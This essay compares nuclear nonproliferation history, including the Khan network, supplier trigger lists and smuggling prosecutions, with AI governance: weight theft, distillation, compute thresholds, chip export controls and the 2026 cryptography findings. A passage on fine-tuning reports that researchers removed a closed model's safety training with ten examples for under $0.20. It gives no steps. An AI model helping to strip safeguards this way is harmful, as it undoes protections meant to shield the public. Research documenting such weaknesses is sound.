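
AI research also involves tacit knowledge. Engineers learn which experiments are worth running and how to fix a training run that is going wrong, and much of this never appears in a paper. They take this knowledge with them when they leave a company, as Zippe took the Soviet design with him. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can go to court over stolen files. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about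 the company's AI computing systems. It is much harder to stop people from using their general skills at a new job.

Security clearances could reduce the number of people who know the most sensitive methods. The AEC could keep its group to 495 people because the government paid for most of the work and few people wanted to do it. AI companies employ thousands of people and compete for the same researchers. A government could still restrict access to a narrow set of findings, but it could hardly require clearances for the whole field without slowing it badly. In 1960, Groth similarly warned that state secrecy would discourage research and investment.

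### Stolen weights, distillation and open release

Weights are easier to keep secret than methods in one respect. A company can sell access to a model for years without showing anyone the weights, and few of its employees need to copy them. But once the weights leak, nobody can recall them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online.

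Stolen weights lose much of their value with time. If the best open-weight models are six or seven months behind, a thief who copies today's leading model gets a head start of roughly that long over someone who waits for a free one. Companies therefore have to protect a model well in its first months, when its abilities are new and defenders are least prepared, but they don't have to protect it for decades, as governments must protect bomb designs. Gomes suggests using chips with a sealed-off area for computation, so that even the machine's operator cannot read the weights.

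The US government briefly tried to control weights by law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful open one. Like the centrifuge agreement, it covered only what was not yet public. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it bureaucratic and harmful to innovation, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The licence requirement would have restrained companies that obey the law, but it would not have directly prevented the theft of weights.

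Distillation is harder to prevent because a company has to give its customers useful answers and cannot always tell which of them are using those answers to train a rival model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it was building better detection and sharing information about the campaigns with other AI companies. Such measures can make copying slower and more expensive. Gomes also lists watermarks and "fingerprints", which may show afterwards where a copied ability came from.

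A developer that releases a model openly gives up secrecy deliberately. The website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. No government can recall them, and a government that forbids its own developers to publish weights cannot stop developers elsewhere. Gomes also argues that restriction may make matters worse by driving users to foreign providers and unmonitored tools, especially in poorer countries that cannot train their own models.

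The evidence for that is uneven. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that employees break workplace bans, but it has little to do with whether keeping a dangerous model closed reduces harm. His argument about *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model, is better. Researchers removed the safety training from a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20, because the company let customers fine-tune it. Keeping weights secret is therefore not enough if customers can alter the model. Still, OpenAI can close an account or change what it allows, while the publisher of an open model cannot control downloaded copies.

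### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026 the US government tried to restrict an AI discovery before anyone published it, which it had missed the chance to do with Zippe's work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption in common use, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal the results.

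*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of the companies paused, but a day later *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that all three had, with Anthropic holding back since October and Google since November.

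The NSA is also considering permanent rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit commercial users' ability to find encryption weaknesses with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Faisal adds that the agency would see significant findings first. The clearances would be much like those the AEC required for centrifuge work after 1960.

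On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop attacks.

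The findings were unpublished and few people knew them, so they were easier to keep secret at first than centrifuge technology had been. But two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. The need for tacit knowledge also offers little protection, because a skilled cryptographer who obtains a written proof can check it and begin to use it. Secrecy may therefore last only until developers elsewhere have models as strong as the ones used to make the discoveries.

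That time is valuable because banks, governments and websites can use it to move to the newer encryption, and every system they convert makes the secret less dangerous. No country had a similar defence against its neighbour's centrifuges. But officials can't stay completely silent, because they have to tell people to switch. VandeHei reports that the findings led the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Like the press reports of 1960, the warning may show rivals where to look, but this time the public needed the information.

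The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, on the grounds that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at the American companies would mainly stop the people most likely to find the next weakness and warn others about it. A short pause could still help if those companies are well ahead and organisations use the time to change their encryption. There is a stronger case for restricting access to a particular attack, because this gives defenders time without stopping the search for further weaknesses. The Atomic Energy Commission staff made a similar choice in 1960, when they recommended secrecy together with a larger American research programme costing about $6 million over three years. They wanted the research to go ahead whether or not the allies agreed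 to keep the secret.

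## Listing the equipment that may not be freely sold

A government that can't keep a design secret can still try to withhold the equipment needed to build it. Exporting countries published their first common list of such equipment in 1974 and have extended it several times since, usually after some country exposed a gap in it.

### How a trigger list works

The NPT's safeguards condition covers exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material, but the treaty doesn't define the phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. The group, now known as the Zangger Committee (2026), still maintains the resulting trigger list. The list covers items designed for nuclear work, such as finished centrifuges. It excludes machine tools that could make centrifuge parts,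 because factories also use them for other things.

The committee set three conditions for a sale to a state outside the treaty. The buyer must not use the material involved for explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on it, and must impose the same safeguards on anyone it re-exports the goods to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments, keeps a similar list but sets more conditions. Its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) lists formal assurances from the buyer's government, protection against theft, and the seller's consent before the buyer passes on sensitive items such as enrichment equipment. Since 1994 members are also supposed to refuse a sale that might contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer meets every formal condition.

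A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government, which decides. The NSG can't approve or block a sale, and its guidelines have legal force only where members write them into national law. It has no secretariat. Its members change the lists by consensus, so any one of them can hold up an amendment.

A separate list covers dual-use items. To be listed, an item must be "significant" for a weapons programme and also "controllable", which rules out widely available goods. When one member refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, and they are expected to consult it before approving the same sale. Otherwise a buyer turned away in one country could place the order in another.

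### A list that missed Pakistan's purchases

The committee's first list came out in September 1974, more than four years after the treaty took effect, and was already inadequate. India had tested a nuclear device that May, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and wanted no part in a committee tied to it. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government files to show how the United States tried to solve these problems with a new group, the future NSG. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975. They quickly agreed on a list and most of the rules, which fifteen governments published in February 1978, almost four years after India's test.

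The suppliers could not agree to require *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the imported equipment. Without them, a state could import a reactor under inspection and run a secret plant elsewhere. France objected that this requirement would discriminate against states outside the NPT, including France. British officials considered a compromise under which safeguards would also apply to any plant that handled safeguarded material, but the Americans doubted it would work. President Carter's administration then turned to reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and set up a separate international study of it. After September 1977, the full group did not meet for almost fourteen years.

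Pakistan did much of its buying during those years. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan was looking for inverters, electrical equipment also used in lifts and other machinery, and concluded that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Inverters were not on any country's trigger list. With no group to consult, Britain had to restrict its own exports and then approach eleven other countries one by one. It left out the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Moscow would use the issue to draw Pakistan closer. In October 1978, six months after Pakistan first enriched uranium, a British trade official accepted the ban but openly doubted whether it would work and worried about its effect on ordinary trade.

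In 1981 Britain proposed international controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, which had more members than the NSG and could claim a basis in the treaty. But the committee could list only equipment designed for nuclear use, which excluded most of what Pakistan was buying. In February 1984 the committee added more detail on centrifuges to its list. The committee's own history attributes the change to advances in technology and doesn't mention Pakistan, whose enrichment plant became fully operational that year.

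### What changed after Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had inspectors in the country, but it bought dual-use goods that no international list covered and used them to make trigger-list items itself. The discovery of its programme after the 1991 Gulf War led the NSG to reconvene in The Hague that March. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later said that governments had known about the problem for years and that the war gave them the political support to act.

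Nonproarchive's *Pages 41-43 from FCO 177-101* (2023) summarises a British file from the time in which officials worked out what a dual-use list would need. They doubted that a document published through the IAEA could create real obligations, so they wanted a separate list for dual-use goods, with regular updates, exchanges of information, and agreed licensing policies. The working group needed only four meetings over nine months. Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament, reports that 27 countries adopted the new controls that year and brought the 1978 trigger list into line with other international controls. The first dual-use list had about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The group also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which France could now accept because it was joining the NPT.

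Even a good dual-use list leaves out most of what a factory needs. In 2004 the NSG adopted a *catch-all* rule, which gives members a legal basis for controlling an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Some members' national rules of this kind dated from the early 1990s. The group's history gives no reason for the decision, but the rule came a few months after Khan's confession.

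| Step | Problem behind it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First trigger list, 1974 | The NPT left a key phrase undefined | 4 years after the treaty took effect |
| NSG guidelines, 1978 | India's nuclear test | Almost 4 years |
| More detail on centrifuges, 1984 | Pakistan's purchases, which Britain noticed in 1976 | 8 years |
| Dual-use list, 1992 | Unlisted goods bought by Pakistan and then Iraq | 16 years after Britain noticed, about 1 year after Iraq's exposure |
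| Full-scope safeguards, 1992 | India's test | 18 years |
| Catch-all rule, 2004 | Unlisted goods for suspect buyers | Months after Khan's confession |

Suppliers were already discussing dual-use goods, which they called "grey areas", in the 1970s, so the delays had little to do with ignorance. Agreement could take more than a decade unless a scandal made refusal embarrassing, in which case suppliers agreed within about a year.

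Catch-all rules are harder to enforce than lists because a customs officer can check a crate's contents against a list, but a catch-all rule applies only if somebody knows or suspects the end use. In Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's Quest For the F6 in its UF6* (2012), Mark Hibbs argued that a huge increase in trade in unlisted goods would make these rules critical. Catch-all rules also bind only the countries that adopt them. Malaysia, where the SCOPE factory made parts for Libya, was not in the group.

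### What the lists achieved

According to *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, export controls can't completely block proliferation, but they make weapons programmes harder and more expensive, which buys time for other measures.

There is reasonable evidence that foreign supplies mattered. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, find that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years depended on them in important ways. But according to MIT News, Kemp finds that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. These findings can both be right if the controls mainly hinder governments that rely on buying the equipment for a plant. Those governments pay more, wait longer and often get bad parts, as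 Libya did, while the controls hinder a country with a competent engineering team much less.

The clearest benefit was early warning. Britain worked out what Pakistan was doing from its purchases, about two years before Pakistan enriched any uranium. Inverters were not on the trigger list in 1976, so the warning came from paying attention to trade. Albright and colleagues want governments to keep *watch lists* of goods that are suspicious only in combination, and to encourage companies to report odd enquiries. A list helps because sellers must ask who the buyer is and licence applications leave a record.

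Buyers also learn to avoid listed items. Iran switched to a different material for its advanced centrifuges when sanctions covered the one it preferred, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq bought tools instead of components, and North Korea moved quickly to making parts at home. These substitutions probably took time, but they also left the buyers less dependent on foreign sellers and less exposed to the next restriction.

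New suppliers also weaken the lists. McGoldrick notes in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that more and more countries outside the NSG can make and export relevant equipment, and that Pakistan and North Korea have already passed on nuclear technology. NSG members have tested the rules too. The Carnegie Endowment describes how Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and China later did the same to Pakistan, although neither buyer had the full-scope safeguards that the guidelines required.

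Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods much earlier if it had kept meeting after 1977, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards. That seems likely, since several members wanted to continue. Earlier controls would hardly have stopped Pakistan, which had its drawings and its suppliers' addresses by the end of 1975. But they might have slowed the later expansion of Pakistan's plant, and Iraq would have found fewer willing sellers.

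### The complaint that suppliers run a cartel

Importing states have always objected that the exporters wrote these rules without them. In 1978 French diplomats warned the British that another meeting would revive the feeling among outsiders that the suppliers were ganging up. At the NPT's latest review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, protested against "undue restrictions" and "non inclusive" export regimes in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). Afsah Qazi, writing in a Pakistani journal, calls the NSG "basically a cartel", and Pakistan's Daily Times says many countries make the same complaint.

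The NSG doesn't closely resemble a commercial cartel, which restricts supply to keep prices up. Its members compete for reactor sales. The group says that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, that few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. These claims come from the group itself, but they are consistent with the volume of nuclear trade.

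The complaint is stronger when it is about which countries the rules favour. The guidelines of the 1970s applied only to buyers without nuclear weapons. In 1975, British officials wanted the talks to produce rules that would not affect Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state or burden its industry. In 2008 the NSG exempted India from the full-scope condition for trade with its safeguarded civilian plants, although India had never signed the NPT and its nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. The Non-Aligned Movement also objects to this kind of favour, which it sees as giving a country outside the treaty an exception from conditions that still bind countries that kept it.

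This resentment matters because exporters need developing countries to adopt and enforce the rules, and a government that considers the rules unfair is unlikely to spend much on doing so. Albright and colleagues expect the most troublesome future suppliers to emerge in these countries, where many people don't regard export controls as essential.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States started to build a similar list for AI in October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Its policy was to refuse most applications, and it also restricted chip-making equipment. The department selected chips by performance, as a dual-use list does, because nobody designs a chip especially for dangerous AI and so the trigger list's test had no equivalent.

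A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400. It later made a similar version of its stronger H100, called the H800.

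In October 2023 the department removed the data-exchange test, which brought both products under control. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the controls by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. The H20 computed far more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory, which is valuable for running large models. The rule measured computing performance, which matters most for training, so it didn't cover a chip whose strength was running models.

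Iraq and Iran had to find their own ways around the nuclear lists, whereas the AI chip manufacturer found legal ways around the chip controls for its customers, at great expense. The US Commerce Department closed the first gap in a year and the second in 18 months, when it required licences for the H20 in April 2025. It acted much faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group because the US was changing its own rules and needed nobody's consent, but a large company can still buy a great many chips in a year.

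The United States also tried a worldwide system. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which contained the controls on model weights, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Most of the rest would have faced national caps equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, with higher limits for buyers who accepted security conditions. Like the trigger list, the rule offered access in return for assurances. The European Commission made a familiar complaint, objecting that the rule put some members of the European Union in the favoured group and others in the middle one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but the controls on China remained.

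The administration then loosened those controls. In July 2025 it said it would license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would consider applications individually for chips that scored below 21,000 and had a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. More powerful chips still faced a presumption of refusal.

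The department can rewrite these licensing policies without Congress, and the American position on chips for China changed three times between April and December 2025, so the January 2026 terms may no longer apply. Taking a share of the revenue also weakens the claim that the control exists for security. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the United States will relax the restriction for money, which is closer to how a cartel behaves than anything the NSG has done.

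### One lithography company and many workshops

Chips are far easier to control at the source than centrifuges. Ordinary workshops in several countries made parts for Libya's centrifuges, whereas a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory that goes into them. Sastry and colleagues consider this concentration one of the main reasons to govern AI through computing power. To restrict chipmaking equipment, the United States needed agreement from only a few governments, mainly the Dutch and the Japanese, while the NSG needs agreement from 48.

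Chips also keep changing, so a country that learns to make today's chips will be behind again when the leaders bring out the next generation. The basic centrifuge, by contrast, has hardly changed since the 1960s, and a country that learned to build it had the same machine as everyone else who built one.

But a bottleneck at the most advanced step doesn't prevent work with older equipment. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, but the company sold China many machines of the previous type. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on such equipment, reaching a level of miniaturisation that American controls were meant to prevent. Iraq had similarly bought unlisted tools and used them to make the listed components itself.

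### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws set a threshold for the training run instead of the chip. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. A 2025 California law on the safety of the most advanced models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Two models show how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the European threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released three years later, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's estimate, which puts it just below, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the model might be above the threshold. Even its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, scored higher than GPT-4. A law that treats the weaker model as the riskier one doesn't measure risk very well.

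A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Growing budgets also put more models above it, including some that are unremarkable by the time they appear. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is meant to cover. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as budgets grow. The United States did this with its export limits on powerful computers. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. If lawmakers are worried about a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, they have to lower the threshold as methods improve.

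The law could lower the threshold by a formula, so that a threshold T would become T/gᵗ after t years, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. But estimates of g run from 1.6 to 10, so nobody could choose the rate with confidence. A safer approach would be for a regulator to test models just below the threshold at fixed intervals and lower it when one of them shows the ability in question. The regulator would need the power to change the threshold without a new law. It would also need a deadline for each review, because the NSG's history shows that reviews can lapse when they depend on every member wanting to hold them. Finally, it would need rules for counting distillation, which can give a small model abilities that took a great deal of compute to create.

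Under the European law, the European Commission can amend the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, which works rather like a catch-all rule. California requires a state agency to recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Either system could act faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose last full review of its lists began in 2010 and took three years to produce 54 amendments.

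Frequent updating only works up to a point, however, because each reduction in the threshold brings in more developers, and eventually the law would cover university groups and small companies whose models are mostly harmless. Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing out of such rules. Once a dangerous ability costs only tens of thousands of dollars to train, a compute threshold can't separate the people worth watching from everyone else.

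### Huawei as a test of substitution

China wanted to make its own chips long before the American controls of 2022, but the controls helped Huawei win customers. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and the mature software that goes with them, and the restrictions gave them a reason to accept Huawei's inferior alternative. The Chinese government has added to the pressure by discouraging companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the United States allowed.

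DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on the chips. The code may matter as much as the chips, because it lets other companies adopt Huawei's hardware without solving the same software problems.

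This shows that Chinese chips can run a competitive model for paying customers, but not that they can train one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Newer chips may have solved those problems. Huawei's earlier chips also weren't entirely domestic, since TSMC had manufactured many of them for an intermediary before it discovered where they were going.

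Quantity remains the bigger weakness. Epoch AI's researchers expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. More than four years after the controls began, China, one of the world's largest economies, still can't replace what it is unable to buy. By comparison, 15 British engineers developed a centrifuge in about 15 months. This is good evidence that an export list can stay effective longer for chips than it did for enrichment equipment, though it may not do so indefinitely. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

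A shortage of chips also restrains China's AI industry as a whole more than it restrains the country's best models. Even if the gap in computing power widened from tenfold to 25-fold, the best Chinese models would fall only about three months further behind, assuming that each year methods improve tenfold and China's computing power triples. But the shortage limits how many people and businesses those models can serve, because every copy needs chips. That is a considerable help to a government worried about China's large-scale economic and military use of AI. It helps much less if the worry is one dangerous capability, because a developer may be able to train and run a model that has it with a small share of the chips China already has.

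## Catching those who sell anyway

An export list restrains only sellers who obey the law or fear punishment for breaking it. For almost thirty years, Khan's suppliers had little reason to fear punishment. Around the time his network collapsed, governments adopted two measures against such sellers. One helps countries stop suspicious shipments in transit, and the other requires every state to outlaw private dealing in weapons of mass destruction.

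### Intercepting cargo and outlawing the trade

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but it had to be released because no law forbade the delivery. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Participating governments promise to stop and search suspicious cargoes where their own laws allow it. The United States also signed agreements with countries that register many merchant ships, so it can quickly get permission to board them. More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative, though China and India have not.

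In 2007, Breivik and Toft called the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts from the BBC China the greatest achievement of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). But John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation at the time of the seizure, later said it came from a separate effort. Either way, the seizure depended on informants. According to one account cited by RUSI, officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. The PSI is useful once an investigation has found a cargo, but it can't find cargoes by searching ships at random.

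In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. States must not help private parties obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such parties to make, acquire or transfer them. They must also protect related materials, police their borders, and control exports, goods in transit and the financing of the trade. Many countries lacked such laws. Time (2011) reported that in many places it was not illegal to smuggle technology for nuclear weapons.

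The resolution targets people and companies acting without a state's lawful authority. Khan's sales to Libya were the kind of trade that states must now punish if he acted alone, as Musharraf maintained. But the duty to criminalise private dealing would hardly apply to a sale that Pakistan's army had approved.

A committee of the Security Council reviews what states have done. In its 2011 review, it counted 140 states with laws against proliferation, up from 65 in 2006. By the 2016 review, 176 of the UN's 193 members had filed at least one report on their measures, and by 2022 all but a handful had. These figures are a weak measure of enforcement, because the committee mostly records which laws exist and its small group of experts can't check whether customs officers apply them. The committee can arrange help for a state that lacks the means to comply, but it can't punish one that does nothing.

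### What happened in court

Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the Khan network had more than 50 key members. By September 2011, according to *Time*, none of them was in prison.

| Country | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Rainer Vollmerich | A little over seven years (2005) |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years (2008), of which he served two |
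| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | 18 years on paper, mostly house arrest in practice |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | Four months and a large fine (2005) |
| Switzerland | Urs and Marco Tinner | 50 and 41 months (2012), already served |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner, their father | 24 months, suspended (2012) |
| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir | No charge, but four years in detention under a security law |

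Prosecutors often could not prove that a seller knew what the goods were for. In a 2006 Carnegie Council talk, *Shopping for Bombs*, the BBC journalist Gordon Corera explains that a supplier could say he thought a part was for the Libyan oil company. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that the Dutch court that convicted Slebos found prosecutors had not proved he intended the goods for nuclear use. Slebos later said he had been in touch with "maybe even a thousand" companies across Europe.

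Lerch's case shows how much prosecutors can depend on other governments. Switzerland extradited him only on condition that Germany drop a treason charge. He still faced up to 15 years under a law on weapons of war, but prosecutors needed witnesses to show that he had knowingly helped a bomb programme, as Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* explains. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany, and the court could not admit his written statement because the defence could not cross-examine him. The CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share what they knew. Lerch's first trial had collapsed because the German government withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. He eventually admitted to illegal exports in a plea bargain.

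The Tinners' case was difficult for a different reason. They had also worked for the CIA, and in June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with one of its front companies. After the Swiss began to investigate, the Bush administration pressed them to treat the family leniently, and the Swiss government secretly ordered about 900,000 computer files destroyed. Copies survived elsewhere, and the prosecutors rebuilt their case. The judges thought the agreed sentences, at about 20% of the maximum, were too low, and they didn't accept the CIA work as an important excuse. They approved the deal anyway because a full trial might have collapsed. The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012) reports that all three left court free.

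Albright and Rietz think the verdict will be a strong deterrent, but their own figures make that hard to believe. The judges heard that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, nearly all of it from Tahir, and could not establish how much remained. Someone considering a similar offer would expect several years in custody at worst and a good chance of never being tried.

### Why the intelligence services waited

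Much of the evidence was secret because intelligence services had watched Khan for decades without stopping him. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports that Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said the CIA asked in 1975 and again in 1986 for Khan to be left alone. Corera explains the early inaction differently, saying officials did not believe a developing country could master enrichment.

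European services later monitored the suppliers' phones and order books. One businessman told Corera he knew the services watched every deal he did with Khan. But the services failed to notice when these men began to supply other countries, which Breivik and Toft consider the crucial mistake.

The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, learned of the Libyan deal in about 2000 but waited three years to act. They considered blowing up plants in Malaysia and decided against it. Khan was a national hero whom Pakistan protected, and after September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. The agencies also had to convince other governments that their intelligence was sound, and an early arrest would probably have warned the rest of the network.

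This last period of waiting led to the seizure and helped bring about Libya's disarmament. Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament in March 2004 that Britain had gathered information on the suppliers "for many years" and was now closing the network down (Hansard 2004). *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler 2004), an official review, called the result "a remarkable tribute" to the agencies. Some praise was to be expected, since the review, by its own account, chose cases in which intelligence had helped to expose a programme.

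The delay also did damage that no later arrest could undo. From 2002, members of the network copied secret centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai, and Corera could not say where the copies had gone. On balance, the three years before the seizure seem defensible because the agencies were working towards a particular result. The earlier decades are much harder to defend, because the agencies learned a great deal about Khan but their governments had no plan for using that knowledge, and Iran received its drawings and its first machines.

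Investigators who want to learn more about chip smugglers can reasonably let a crate sail, since they can seize it at the next port. Waiting is dangerous when someone is stealing model weights, because the buyer has the whole file as soon as the transfer ends.

### Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards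 (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

American prosecutors had brought several cases by then:

- In August 2025 they charged two people in California over exports of Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars.
- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over about 400 A100 chips that had reached China and further shipments that officers had stopped.
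- In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.
- In March 2026 they charged three people connected with an American server maker, alleging a scheme that involved about $2.5 billion of servers, some of which went to China.

US law allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberately breaching export controls, far more than most of Khan's suppliers faced. Prosecutors still have to prove intent, and they may now also struggle to convince a jury that a chip is a grave threat when the government is willing to license it. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

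Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, or about 130,000 a year at that rate, but the newest chips cost more, so the true number may be lower. The two estimates are fairly close, but both rest on partial evidence because smugglers hide their trade.

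Assuming the same price per chip, the Texas case covers perhaps 5,000 chips, less than a twentieth of the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If that estimate is right and the average smuggled chip is as powerful as an H100, the chips smuggled that year have more computing power than Huawei's Horinger data centre, which is equal to 81,000 H100s.

Even so, smuggling may do little to bring China's best models closer to the American ones. If smuggled chips raised China's total compute by half, its developers would match a given American model only about six weeks sooner. This again assumes that each year methods improve tenfold and China's compute triples.

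### Checking where the chips are

Governments can also check on chips after a sale. In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the stated business is real. The US Commerce Department makes these checks before granting some licences and after some deliveries, but it has very few people to do them. Grunewald and Fist found that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. A visit shows only where the chips were that day, and American officials can't make visits in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

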